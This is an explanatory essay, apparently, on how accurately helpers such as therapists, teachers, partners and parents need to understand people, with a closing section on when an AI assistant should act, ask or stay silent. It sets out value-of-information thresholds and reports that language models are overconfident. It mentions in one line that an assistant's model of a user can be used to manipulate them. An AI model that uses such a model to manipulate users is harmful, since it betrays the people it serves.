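| | Worsening clients caught, of 40 | False alarms | Predictions right, of 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 1 | 2 | 509 (93%) |
| Predicting that nobody will get worse | 0 | 0 | 510 (93%) |
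| Questionnaire, with alarms for 20% | 36 | 74 | 472 (86%) |

The questionnaire would be wrong more often than the therapists but far more useful, because the kind of error a helper makes can matter more than the number of errors. A false alarm leads to a conversation about how things are going, while a missed warning may leave someone in a treatment that is harming them.

The comparison somewhat favored the computer, because the outcome was the client's final score on the questionnaire and only the computer had the earlier scores. But the comparison is useful largely because it sets therapists' inferences about how clients felt against predictions made from clients' own answers. According to research Lambert cites, clients also hide their negative reactions during sessions, so watching them more closely may not help much.

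Therapists often miss deterioration even after it has happened. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre. Before each session, the client's score had worsened by at least 14 points on a 180-point scale, the smallest change unlikely to be measurement error. Therapists recorded that the client was worse in only 15 of the notes (21%), and recorded an improvement in two. In 41 cases where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, they recorded the change in 13 (32%). Some therapists may have noticed and not written it down, though it would be odd to leave out such a large, sudden decline.

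Since 2001, dozens of trials have tested what happens when therapists receive such scores regularly, a practice researchers call progress feedback. In the early trials by Lambert's group, it mainly helped clients who were not already improving. Among clients who had gone off track, 20.1% ended therapy worse off under usual care, compared with 5.5% when therapists received feedback and a set of tools for working out what was wrong. The share who clearly benefited was 22.3% under usual care and 55.5% with feedback and the tools. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system.

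Later estimates are much smaller. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies, some without random assignment, with 21,699 patients in total. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, which puts the average patient with feedback ahead of about 56% of patients without it. The gain was only slightly larger, 0.17, for patients who were off track. Feedback also slightly lowered the odds of dropping out. If 20% of patients with feedback left early, about 23% of patients without it would.

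Even this estimate may be too high. De Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* that many of the trials are weak, and that most measure success with the same questionnaire that supplies the feedback. Patients who know their therapist sees the scores may want to show progress. The estimate could also be too low, because therapists in many trials didn't use the information as intended. In a Dutch trial, only about half of the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited.

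Feedback is meant to work by correcting the therapist's picture of the client. De Jong and colleagues describe a trial that tested this by asking therapists to estimate each client's chances of improving at the first, fifth and tenth sessions. Therapists who received no feedback were too optimistic throughout. Those who received scores without warnings stayed just as optimistic, but their estimates ended up closer to the truth because their clients did better. Only the therapists who received warnings and problem-solving tools had lowered their expectations by the tenth session.

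Warnings that something is wrong are also of limited use to therapists who don't know how to respond. They helped in a trial where therapists had also learned, with their supervisors, how to deal with obstacles to recovery. Warnings alone had no effect in some other studies and may demoralise therapists. In patients with severe personality or mood disorders, feedback has had no effect or possibly a harmful one.

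Lambert gives an example of how it can go well. A student who was about to get married kept asking her therapist, an older man, what he thought of various wedding dresses. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the questionnaire showed that she was getting worse, and a second one showed that she lacked support from people close to her. He realised that her parents disapproved of the groom, and that whenever she asked her mother about the wedding, her mother tried to make her doubt her choice. He suggested a joint session with the parents. The questionnaires helped him see that his explanation wasn't working and roughly where to look for another, though they didn't explain why she kept asking about the dresses.

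### Giving clients the treatment they prefer

A simpler way to use information about clients is to ask what treatment they want and provide it. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift and colleagues, 2018) pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients whose preferences were met did 0.28 standard deviations better than clients whose preferences were not met, who had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out. If 20% of clients who got their preferred treatment dropped out, about 31% of the others would.

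The benefit for symptoms is less certain than the benefit for staying in treatment. *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (2020) covers only randomised trials of psychological and social treatments for people with a mental health diagnosis. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, pooled results from 29 trials with 5,294 patients showed that those who received the treatment they preferred had 38% less dropout and a stronger alliance (the working relationship between client and therapist). But their depression did not improve more than other patients'. One reading is that a patient's preference predicts whether they will stay in a treatment better than it predicts whether the treatment will work. The preference would still be worth knowing, because patients have to attend treatment to benefit from it.

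Most of this research concerns large choices, such as whether to have therapy or medication, and it is hard to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of having a say. Preferences about what happens within a session may have different effects. Simply Psychology's *Session-by-session preference matching strengthens the therapeutic alliance* summarises a 2025 study by Jacobsen and colleagues in which clients had a better working relationship with their therapist when session activities matched what they wanted.

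### Tutors and teachers

Teaching is a useful comparison because a pupil's understanding can be tested more directly than a client's feelings. *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* (Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, 2012) pooled 75 studies and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and pupils' test results. This suggests that teachers are fairly good at judging which pupils know more, but it is weak evidence that they know what a particular pupil has misunderstood.

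In *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?*, Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) studied one-to-one tutors who taught 13- and 14-year-olds how blood circulates. The tutors had some idea of how much of the correct account each pupil had grasped, but they were very poor at identifying the mistaken beliefs the pupil held instead. For example, a pupil may think that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back, without a separate trip to the lungs. A tutor who notices only that the lungs are missing will add a fact about lungs, and the pupil may fit that fact into the single-loop account.

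The pupils still learned a good deal. In an earlier study, *Learning from Human Tutoring* (2001), Chi and colleagues asked tutors to hold back explanations and feedback and only prompt pupils to say more. Those pupils learned as much as pupils whose tutors taught as usual. Much of the benefit of tutoring therefore seems to come from getting pupils to think aloud, which doesn't require the tutor to diagnose anything.

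Teachers' knowledge of common misconceptions does seem to help pupils learn. In *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms*, Sadler, Sonnert and colleagues (2013) gave the same multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 pupils. They also asked the teachers to predict the pupils' most common wrong answer to each question. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, pupils learned much more if their teacher could identify it than if the teacher knew only the right answer. This is baseline knowledge about pupils in general, and it was apparently enough to be useful. The study is again correlational, and teachers who know the common mistakes may be better in other ways.

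The evidence that teachers get better results when they judge their own pupils accurately is less consistent. Helmke and Schrader (1987) found that in German mathematics classes, teachers' accuracy alone helped little. Pupils learned most when an accurate teacher also gave them plenty of cues about what to attend to. Similarly, therapists' accuracy helped more when they used it to explore.

One experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Carpenter, Fennema and colleagues (1989), in *Using Knowledge of Children's Mathematics Thinking in Classroom Teaching*, randomly assigned 20 of 40 first-grade teachers to a month-long workshop on how children work out addition and subtraction problems. Nobody told them how to teach. Over the following year, they listened more than the other 20 teachers to how pupils reached their answers, and knew more about how individual pupils solved problems.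 Their pupils became better at solving problems and knew more number facts, even though the teachers spent less time on those facts. The workshop changed how teachers taught as well as what they knew, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of accuracy. The teachers became more accurate mainly by asking children how they got their answers, and explaining an answer may itself have helped the children learn.

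## When does understanding a partner or a child accurately help, and when does it hurt?

Accurate understanding is only weakly linked to satisfaction in couples, although its benefits ought to be clearest at home. Partners and parents have years to learn about a person, whereas therapists and teachers see people for limited periods and purposes. *Empathic accuracy and relationship satisfaction* (Sened, Lavidor and colleagues, 2017) pooled 21 studies with 2,739 participants and found a correlation of 0.134 between how accurately people read their partners and how satisfied they were with the relationship. If people were split into two equal groups by accuracy, about 54% of the more accurate group would be in the more satisfied half, compared with 46% of the less accurate group. The link was no different for the satisfaction of the partner being read.

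In an earlier, broader analysis, *Through the Eyes of Love*, Fletcher and Kerr (2010) pooled studies of six kinds of judgment, including judgments about love and communication. Accuracy and satisfaction correlated at only 0.03. The two analyses probably reached different results because they counted different things as accuracy. Sened and colleagues included only studies that used Ickes's procedure, which tests how well people read passing thoughts and feelings. Someone may know exactly how patient their partner claims to be and still not notice that the partner is quiet at dinner because something is wrong.

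The broader analysis also shows that accuracy and flattery can go together. Fletcher and Kerr found that people tracked the truth about their partners fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47, and had a slight positive bias on average, though they were too pessimistic about love and communication. In the 38 studies that measured both, tracking and bias were unrelated. People can know their partner's strongest and weakest points and still rate all of them a little too high, much as Ada did with Mira's moods. How people felt about their relationship was related to their bias but, to the researchers' surprise, not to their tracking.

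Happy couples may talk more openly and so be easier to read, which would make accuracy and happiness correlate even if accuracy didn't help. Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships*, avoided this problem with an experiment on 55 couples at a Canadian university. Each person rated themselves and their partner. A computer then showed them a graph of their own ratings on ten traits connected with warmth and intimacy, with a second line that supposedly showed how their partner saw them. The researchers had made up the second line, choosing at random whether it followed the person's own line and whether it sat above it. People felt better about the relationship when the partner's line followed their own, and also when it was flattering. Those who saw a line that did both felt best. But the experiment changed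 only how people believed their partners saw them, so it can't show that accurate partners treat anyone better.

People's beliefs about how well they read others are also a poor guide to how satisfying their relationships are. *Are Empathic People Better Adjusted?* (2023) tested how well 1,126 Canadian undergraduates recognised emotions, asked them how good they thought they were at it, and collected reports from 2,205 informants who knew them. Students who were better at recognising emotions had more satisfying relationships, according to both the students and the informants. Thinking they were good at it didn't predict satisfying relationships, though it did predict greater satisfaction with life in general, which actual ability did not. Differences in cognitive ability didn't explain these results. The study is correlational, and recognising emotions in general is not the same as knowing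 one's own partner. But the informants' agreement makes it less likely that the accurate students were just describing their relationships more favourably.

### Understanding without concern

A small average can hide larger positive and negative effects. Hittner and Haase (2021) point out that the results behind Sened and colleagues' average range from positive to nil to negative. The effect of understanding may depend partly on whether the person who understands also cares.

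In *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough to Facilitate Responsive Behavior in Dyadic Interaction?*, Winczewski, Bowen and Collins asked 91 couples to discuss something stressful, either personal, such as one person's terror of flying, or to do with the relationship. The researchers used videos of the conversations to assess how accurately listeners read their partner's thoughts and feelings, how much concern they felt, and how responsive they were, meaning how far they made the partner feel understood, valued and cared for. Among listeners who felt a lot of concern, the more accurate ones were more responsive, but among those who felt little, accuracy didn't help and may have made them less responsive. UC Santa Barbara's *‘Thinking and Feeling’* quotes Winczewski describing a listener who has heard about the fight with the boss 17 times and knows exactly how the partner feels, but doesn't care.

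The researchers measured listeners' concern but didn't manipulate it, so the unconcerned listeners may have differed in other ways. For example, some may already have been fed up with the relationship. The result is still plausible, because knowing what someone needs helps them only if you are inclined to provide it.

Partners also respond to signs that someone is trying to understand them. Cohen, Schulz and colleagues (2012), in *Eye of the Beholder*, had 156 couples discuss recent incidents in which one had upset the other. The researchers picked out the six most emotional half-minutes of each couple's discussions, and both people reported what they had felt in each, what they thought their partner had felt, and whether their partner had been trying to understand. Satisfaction was more closely linked to believing that the partner was trying than to accuracy. However, satisfied people may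 give their partners more credit for effort.

Results are more mixed for couples in which one partner has chronic pain. In several studies covered by the 2025 review *Empathy and validation in chronic pain couples*, couples were more satisfied when spouses responded with empathy and acknowledged the patient's feelings. Another study found no such link, and in one, men with chronic pain were less satisfied when their spouses often responded this way. The review also covers a study that found no significant link between how accurately partners judged the pain itself and how the relationship was going.

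### Which feelings are worth noticing?

Reading a partner's negative emotions accurately seems to matter more than reading positive ones. In Sened and colleagues' analysis, accuracy's correlation with satisfaction was 0.171 for negative emotions and 0.068, indistinguishable from zero, for positive ones. That makes sense if missing a partner's good mood does little harm but missing their distress leaves them without comfort. However, negative emotions include feelings that call for very different responses.

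Le, Côté and colleagues (2020) studied 111 couples in *The Distinct Effects of Empathic Accuracy*. Partners took turns asking each other to change something, such as phone use, chores or pessimism. After each discussion, both rated their own and their partner's emotions on a ten-point scale. Couples got on better, according to a combination of their own and observers' ratings, when people accurately judged their partner's shame, guilt and embarrassment, whether they were asking for the change or being asked. Someone who sees that a partner is ashamed learns that the partner already accepts some of the complaint.

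Le and colleagues expected that accurately noticing a partner's anger, contempt and resentment would do harm, but they found no such effect. Discussions went worse when one partner felt more of these emotions, whether or not the other judged them correctly. Many earlier studies could not have detected this, because they scored accuracy by subtracting one partner's rating from the other's. Someone who rates a partner's anger at 2 when it is 1 gets the same score as someone who rates it at 9 when it is 8, even though the second partner is much angrier. Le and colleagues included both ratings in their analysis, so they could separate the effect of anger from the effect of noticing it.

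Even accuracy about shame and guilt had limited benefits, since it didn't make anyone more willing to change. Once the researchers allowed for how serious the problem was, discussions went best when the person being asked to change slightly underestimated the other's shame and guilt.

Noticing a partner's boredom does seem to matter. Across the three studies of *Are you tired of "us?"* (2023), people were less satisfied, committed and trusting only when their partner was very bored with the relationship and they recognised it. The bored partners also reported worse relationships when the other person had noticed how bored they were. A person can respond to a partner's embarrassment with reassurance, but it is harder to know how to respond to a partner's boredom.

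### When people would rather not know

People may avoid acquiring knowledge that hurts. Researchers call this motivated inaccuracy, and much of the evidence comes from Ickes and the psychologist Jeffry Simpson. In 1995, Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone had dating couples rate and discuss pictures of people of the opposite sex whom they might later meet. Each partner then watched a recording of the discussion and guessed what the other had been thinking. People were least accurate when they were close to their partner, felt insecure about the relationship, and had discussed very attractive people. Each of these factors lowered accuracy further by making the relationship seem more threatened.

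Overlooking a partner's thoughts sometimes appeared to protect the relationship. Cohen and colleagues report that insecure couples in that study who read each other less accurately were more likely to be together several months later. They also describe a 2003 study in which married couples discussed an unresolved problem. When a spouse was having thoughts that threatened the marriage, people who read those thoughts accurately felt less close afterwards. Not everyone manages to overlook such thoughts. *When accuracy hurts* (1999) found that dating partners who were especially anxious about their relationships read each other more accurately in a threatening situation, and felt more distress. This may partly explain why such people tend to have turbulent, unstable relationships.

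These findings have other possible explanations. Insecure people may have scored low on accuracy because they were too upset to concentrate, or even because they imagined something worse than the truth, since the score doesn't measure the direction of their mistakes. Couples who separated may also have already had more to worry about. And a relationship that lasts is not always good for the people in it. Someone whose partner is lying to them, or planning to leave, may be better off finding out early.

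Cohen and colleagues' results also count against the idea that accuracy usually hurts during conflict. When women read their partner's negative feelings accurately, both partners were more satisfied, and women were more satisfied when their partners read theirs accurately. The researchers had predicted that people who read their partner's negative feelings well would be less satisfied. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* (2025) notes that recent studies have not fully confirmed motivated inaccuracy, though research on people with severe psychological symptoms has found it. Accuracy seems to hurt only in exceptional cases, mainly when people feel threatened by what they find.

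### How often must a parent get it right?

Research on infants comes closer than research on couples to quantifying how good a caregiver must be. A securely attached baby goes to its caregiver for comfort when upset and otherwise feels safe enough to explore. Sensitivity is the caregiver's ability to interpret the baby's needs accurately and respond promptly and appropriately. It accounts for surprisingly little of the difference between secure and insecure babies, and for even less in poor families, although it was long the leading explanation.

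*Secure Base Provision* (Woodhouse, Scott and colleagues, 2020) tried a different measure on 83 low-income mothers and their babies. The researchers had chosen unusually irritable babies, according to White's *Secure Infant Attachment*. They observed the pairs in a laboratory at four and a half months and at home on three half-hour visits between seven and nine months, then assessed the babies' attachment at twelve months. When a baby cried, the researchers looked at whether the mother ended up holding it chest to chest until it was fully calm. It didn't matter if she was slow to pick it up or said "Come on, don't cry" first. When the baby was not crying, they looked at whether she let it explore without interrupting or frightening it.

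Babies whose mothers did well on this measure had about a 71% chance of becoming securely attached, compared with 30% for the others. Sensitivity did not significantly predict attachment. The researchers had expected that calming the baby in at least half of the observed crying episodes would be enough for secure attachment, because babies learn what usually happens. They report that the results supported this.

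White's article sums this up as getting it right half the time, where "half" refers to how crying episodes ended, not how often the mother read the baby correctly. A mother might wrongly guess hunger, then a wet nappy, then wind, and still succeed by holding the baby until it settled. The result also doesn't show an abrupt change at 50%. Almost three in ten babies whose mothers did well were still insecure. The study was observational, and babies who are easier to calm might become secure more readily whatever their mothers do.

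If a mother frightened her crying baby, however, by growling, looming suddenly into its face, or pretending to leave, the baby was insecure even if the researchers saw this only once, according to Woodhouse. Behavior seen in a few hours of observation probably happens more often at home, so this doesn't prove that a single fright does lasting harm. But it is hard to judge caregivers by how often they succeed without also knowing what happens the rest of the time.

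### Helpers with no bond of their own

Much of this evidence comes from people with good reason to care about each other. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* counted 79 studies that used Ickes's procedure, of which 24 tested romantic couples and six tested caregivers or counsellors. Accuracy may look more beneficial in such studies than it would among people who are indifferent or hostile to each other. An AI assistant doesn't share a home or a future with its user, so nothing guarantees the concern that Winczewski and colleagues found necessary. How it uses an accurate model of the user depends on what its developers have trained it to aim for, and such a model can also be used to manipulate the user.

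The harms to someone who accurately reads another person's feelings, however, mostly shouldn't apply to an AI assistant. An assistant has no relationship to protect by overlooking a user's boredom or irritation. The user may still mind having those feelings detected, as the bored partners perhaps did.

Which feelings are worth reading accurately also depends on the relationship. Blanke et al. (2016) studied 102 younger and 106 older women who talked in pairs in a laboratory. In almost all of their analyses, skill at reading positive feelings, but not negative ones, predicted the women's social adjustment. Couples show the reverse pattern, so an assistant's designers can't assume that the errors that matter most in a marriage also matter most to its users.

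Effort is harder to carry over from partners to AI. When a tired partner tries to understand, the attempt is some evidence of affection because it takes effort. A program can produce sympathetic words with almost none. In *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, Riehm (2026) offers an untested theory of how people can go on feeling understood by a partner or a chatbot that doesn't understand them. Riehm separates felt understanding from demonstrated understanding, which consists of claims about a person that are specific enough for that person to check. Telling someone that they need honesty demonstrates nothing, because almost anyone would agree. Riehm expects the illusion to last when the other party rarely says anything checkable about the person, or keeps repeating a claim the person has already corrected. An assistant with a stored profile could easily repeat such a claim if it apologised for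 the mistake but left the profile unchanged.

The caregiving figure depends on feedback that an assistant often lacks. A baby that is still hungry keeps crying, so the mother knows her first guess was wrong and can try again. A user who gets a confident answer to the wrong question may thank the assistant and leave, without the assistant learning that it misunderstood.

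## How sure of a user's wishes must an assistant be before it acts?

An assistant that can't count on being corrected has to judge beforehand whether it understands the user well enough to act. How well it needs to understand them depends on what happens if it is wrong. If it misjudges the tone of a draft email, the user can change a few words, but if it pays the wrong person, the user may never get the money back.

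### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the assistant has read the user correctly, B the benefit of acting if it has, and H the harm if it hasn't. Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, which is better than doing nothing when

p > H/(B + H)

The assistant may also be able to ask, which costs the user c in time and attention. If the answer settles the matter, the assistant then does the right thing, so asking is worth B − c. Acting without asking risks the harm H and also forgoes the benefit B, so it loses (1 − p)(B + H) on average compared with knowing the answer. Acting is better than asking when that loss is smaller than c, which means

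p > 1 − c/(B + H)

Two invented cases show how far apart the requirements can be.

| | B | H | c | Acting beats doing nothing above | Acting beats asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of an email | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Irreversible payment | 10 | 990 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

An assistant that is 90% sure of the tone a user wants should write the email without asking. If it made the payment with the same confidence, it would lose 90 units on average. It should act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is at most one in four for the tone and one in a thousand for the payment.

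Comparing an action with doing nothing matters mainly when the assistant can't ask the user, perhaps because they are asleep. If it can ask, and the benefit at stake outweighs the trouble of asking, asking is always better than doing nothing.

A question is worth asking if the value of information, which is how much learning the answer first would improve a decision's expected outcome, is greater than the loss from asking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer wrote about the value of information in 1961, and Ronald Howard did in 1966. At 60% confidence, writing the email straight away is worth 0.2 and writing it with the answer in hand is worth 1. The answer therefore adds 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 lost by asking. At 80% confidence it adds only 0.4, so the assistant should write the email without asking. An answer that wouldn't change what the assistant does adds nothing, even if it reveals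 a lot about the user.

### An email assistant from 1999

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program built at Microsoft Research that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want the calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

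Horvitz's problem differs slightly from the email and payment cases, because LookOut's users might not want any help. Asking a user who wants no help loses c and gains nothing, so asking is worth only pB − c. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above c/B, and acting beats asking when p is above 1 − c/H. With the payment's numbers, an assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and about 0.999, and pay only when p is higher.

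The thresholds also depend on the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut needs to be more confident. It can be less confident when the user is in a hurry, because a lack of help then does more harm. LookOut came with default values, but users could set their own.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A payment assistant could fill in the form and let the user press send. If a correct draft has a value of 9 and a wrong one has a value of -1, the assistant needs to be only 10% sure before preparing it, instead of 99% sure before paying. Reducing the harm from mistakes is often easier than making an assistant accurate enough to avoid them.

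### Working out whether to ask

Many assistants keep asking questions until their confidence passes a fixed level, such as 90%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with estimating what each question is worth. Language models asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 illnesses, for a reward of 10. In one animal example, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, though it was only 55% confident. The 90% rule would have continued to question 17. In an illness example with the same penalty, the 90% rule stopped at question nine with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis.

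Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when asking a question carried a very high penalty. In one test, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method still asked questions.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published a similar method in September 2026 that forecasts the user's answers. In their question-answering test, it works like this:

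1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts several questions and imagines how a user with each of those intentions would reply.
3. For each imagined reply, it updates the weights and estimates how good its help would then be.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort. Otherwise it acts.

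In a second test, the assistant prepared meals in a simulated household for users played by language models. These users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Using the new method and examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of its own users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

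The question-answering test also shows that being more certain about the user doesn't always lead to better help. A variant that asked questions only to reduce its uncertainty asked up to nine per conversation, against at most 5.6 for the original method, but its answers were no better. When users could correct a wrong answer, the original method relied on corrections in place of some questions. At its most generous setting, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections, with answers of about the same quality.

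An assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by covering every reading of a request. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, one model listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. On this test, such answers scored higher than those from any method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. This approach works for a question about films, but not for a request to pay someone, because the assistant would have to pay everyone the user might have meant.

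### Acting on several guesses at once

An assistant can also choose an action that would help under several guesses about what the user wants. Suppose it sees someone take out a plate and thinks there is a 40% chance they are setting the table for two, a 35% chance for three, and a 25% chance they are making a sandwich. No guess is more likely than not to be right, but a second plate would be useful in the first two cases, so fetching one has a 75% chance of helping. If 75% is sure enough, the assistant can fetch the plate without knowing how many people will eat.

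In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to help in this way. The model observes a person working, lists several possible goals and gives each a probability, which it updates as the person continues. It trains without access to the true goals. It earns a reward when its guesses are plausible and make the person's observed actions likely, plus a bonus for spreading its probabilities instead of settling on one guess too early.

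In simulated apartments, the best version of the model helped a simulated person finish household tasks 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 10.3% when the model kept only its single best guess, and to 5.2% when training left out the bonus for spreading probabilities. Zhang and colleagues then had 12 people do the tasks in the simulator, and the model sped them up by 19.7%. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, sped them up by 23.4%, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

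In these apartments, even a helper that pursued random goals slowed the person by only 2.2%, so it made sense to start fetching things on weak evidence. The same willingness to act would be dangerous in an assistant with access to a bank account.

### Offering help nobody asked for

The decision is harder when the user hasn't asked for anything. *PASK* (Xie, Hu et al., 2026) tested language models on transcripts of 100 real conversations at work, in lessons and in daily life. At each of 3,936 turns, the model could offer the main speaker help or stay silent. Annotators had judged that help was needed at 42% of turns. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

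| Model | Help needed | Silence right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 29.1 | 93.1 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.3 | 90.9 | 61.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9 | 93.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5 | 88.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| IntentFlow | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.2 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that many models are good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. Most of these models stayed silent too often. Qwen3.5-Flash scored 93.1 for staying silent when it should, but its average was only 61.1, and a model that never spoke would average 50. Some models interrupted too often in particular settings. In business discussions, GPT-5-Nano was right 80.5% of the time when help was needed but only 52.7% of the time when it wasn't.

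Making a model more willing to speak usually raises one score and lowers the other. To improve both, a model has to understand the conversation better, which IntentFlow, the team's own model, seems to have learned from training on this task. In long conversations, its average score stayed above 80 throughout, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 85.6 in the opening turns to 70.8 near turn 60.

The models tested were mostly small and fast, and the strongest current ones may do better. A model could score low on turns that needed help either by staying silent or by offering the wrong thing. The average treats a missed chance to help and a needless interruption as equally bad, which suits some users but would annoy others.

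### When confidence is wrong

The thresholds assume that p is known. In practice the assistant estimates p, often from the user's past behavior, which can be a misleading guide to what they want. The estimate is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that when the assistant is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

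Overconfidence matters far more when the stakes are high. Suppose an assistant is right ten percentage points less often than it believes. If it is 80% sure about the email and right 70% of the time, it writes without asking and does 0.1 worse than if it had asked. If it is practically certain about the payment and right 90% of the time, it pays without asking and does 99 worse than if it had asked.

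Language models are often more overconfident than that, at least about whether they will complete a task:

- *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chances before starting a computing task, and all of them overestimated, by 13 to 41 percentage points.
- *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that one model, halfway through long web searches, was 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time.
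- Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks, with average gaps of 0.24 to 0.66.

Matsnev had models rate their doubt about completing a task separately from their doubt about what the user wanted. An assistant told to "find me a shirt" may be confident that it can find one but have no idea of the size. Rating the two doubts separately made models better at telling which requests were too vague, though they completed slightly fewer tasks overall. Even then, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about a tenth of the shopping requests from which Matsnev had removed details.

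Developers can partly correct overconfidence by comparing a model's past confidence with how often it was right. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) did this for factual questions and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. But the method requires known answers, and an assistant often never learns what its user wanted. Good calibration also isn't enough, because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a model that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its reported confidence doesn't distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

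Stored profiles need the same care, because a note that was true last year may be false now. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) estimates the chance that a stored memory is wrong, using evidence such as its age, its source, whether it agrees with other memories, and the model's own confidence. The method then weighs that chance by the harm a mistake would do, with separate weights for failures such as sending something to the wrong recipient.

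It is hard to verify that an assistant meets a very high threshold. An assistant that gets one payment in 500 wrong has about a one in seven chance of making 1,000 payments without a mistake. It takes about 3,000 payments without a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Few people make that many, so the evidence has to come from other users, whose wishes may be easier or harder to predict. For irreversible actions, asking every time is usually safer than trusting a figure like 99.9%.

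### What the rule leaves out

The thresholds also rest on the assumption that users answer correctly when asked, but users misread questions, forget things and change their minds. Suppose a user's answers about payments are right 98% of the time. An assistant that followed them would lose 10 units on an average payment, before counting the inconvenience of asking. It does better to combine the answer with its own reading of what the user wants. If there are two possible payees, and the assistant and the user are each independently right 98% of the time, they are both wrong in only about one in 2,400 of the cases where they agree.

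A user's confirmation is a useful check only if the user's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. If the assistant asks "Pay Anna Berg £500?" and the user taps yes without looking, the answer just repeats the assistant's guess. Asking whom to pay is a better check, though it takes the user more effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." Of the methods compared, theirs still gave the best answers when users couldn't correct them afterwards, but a brush-off is easier to recognise than a confident mistake.

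A single value for c can't capture the burden of every question, because the tenth question annoys people more than the first and some questions are about things they would rather keep private. Dong and colleagues say users should always be able to decline to answer.

The rule counts only what happens to the user, but other people can be harmed too. If a wrong payment also hurts someone else, adding that harm to H raises both thresholds. Some actions hurt others even when the assistant has understood the user perfectly, as when someone wants to forward a friend's private medical news. That harm must be subtracted from the benefit of getting it right, and if it exceeds the benefit, no value of p is high enough to justify acting. Asking the user what they want doesn't help, because the assistant already knows.

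A popular assistant also makes the same decision for millions of people. At the payment threshold of 0.999, a million payments made without asking include about 1,000 mistakes. Each mistake is a loss of 1,000 units, counting the benefit the user missed, so the total loss is a million units. Asking everyone would also lose a million units, one for each user. Under this rule, a small nuisance for a million people counts the same as a serious loss for a thousand. Anyone who thinks the serious losses should count for more will want a higher threshold.

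Those losses may fall mostly on particular groups of users. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an assistant that misreads a particular dialect or way of being polite will misread it in everyone who uses it. It could be right 99.9% of the time overall and still be wrong one time in ten for the 1% of users it understands worst. Paying without asking would lose those users 90 units on average, and the overall accuracy figure would not show this.

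## Can a small error about how people choose produce a large error about what they want?

An assistant usually infers what a user wants from what the user has done before, but the same action can have several explanations. Someone who orders the same lunch every day may love it, may be saving money, or may never have read the rest of the menu. To infer what that person wants, the assistant has to assume something about how people choose. That assumption is never exactly right, and researchers disagree about how much harm a small error in it does.

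### Working backwards from choices

Reward inference is working out what someone wants from what they do, by way of an assumed model of how people choose. The system observes some behaviour, works out how people with various wants would have behaved, and looks for the wants that best explain what it saw. Most systems assume that people pick better options more often, though not always:

probability of choosing an option = exp(β × its value to the person) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

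Here exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option they value most.

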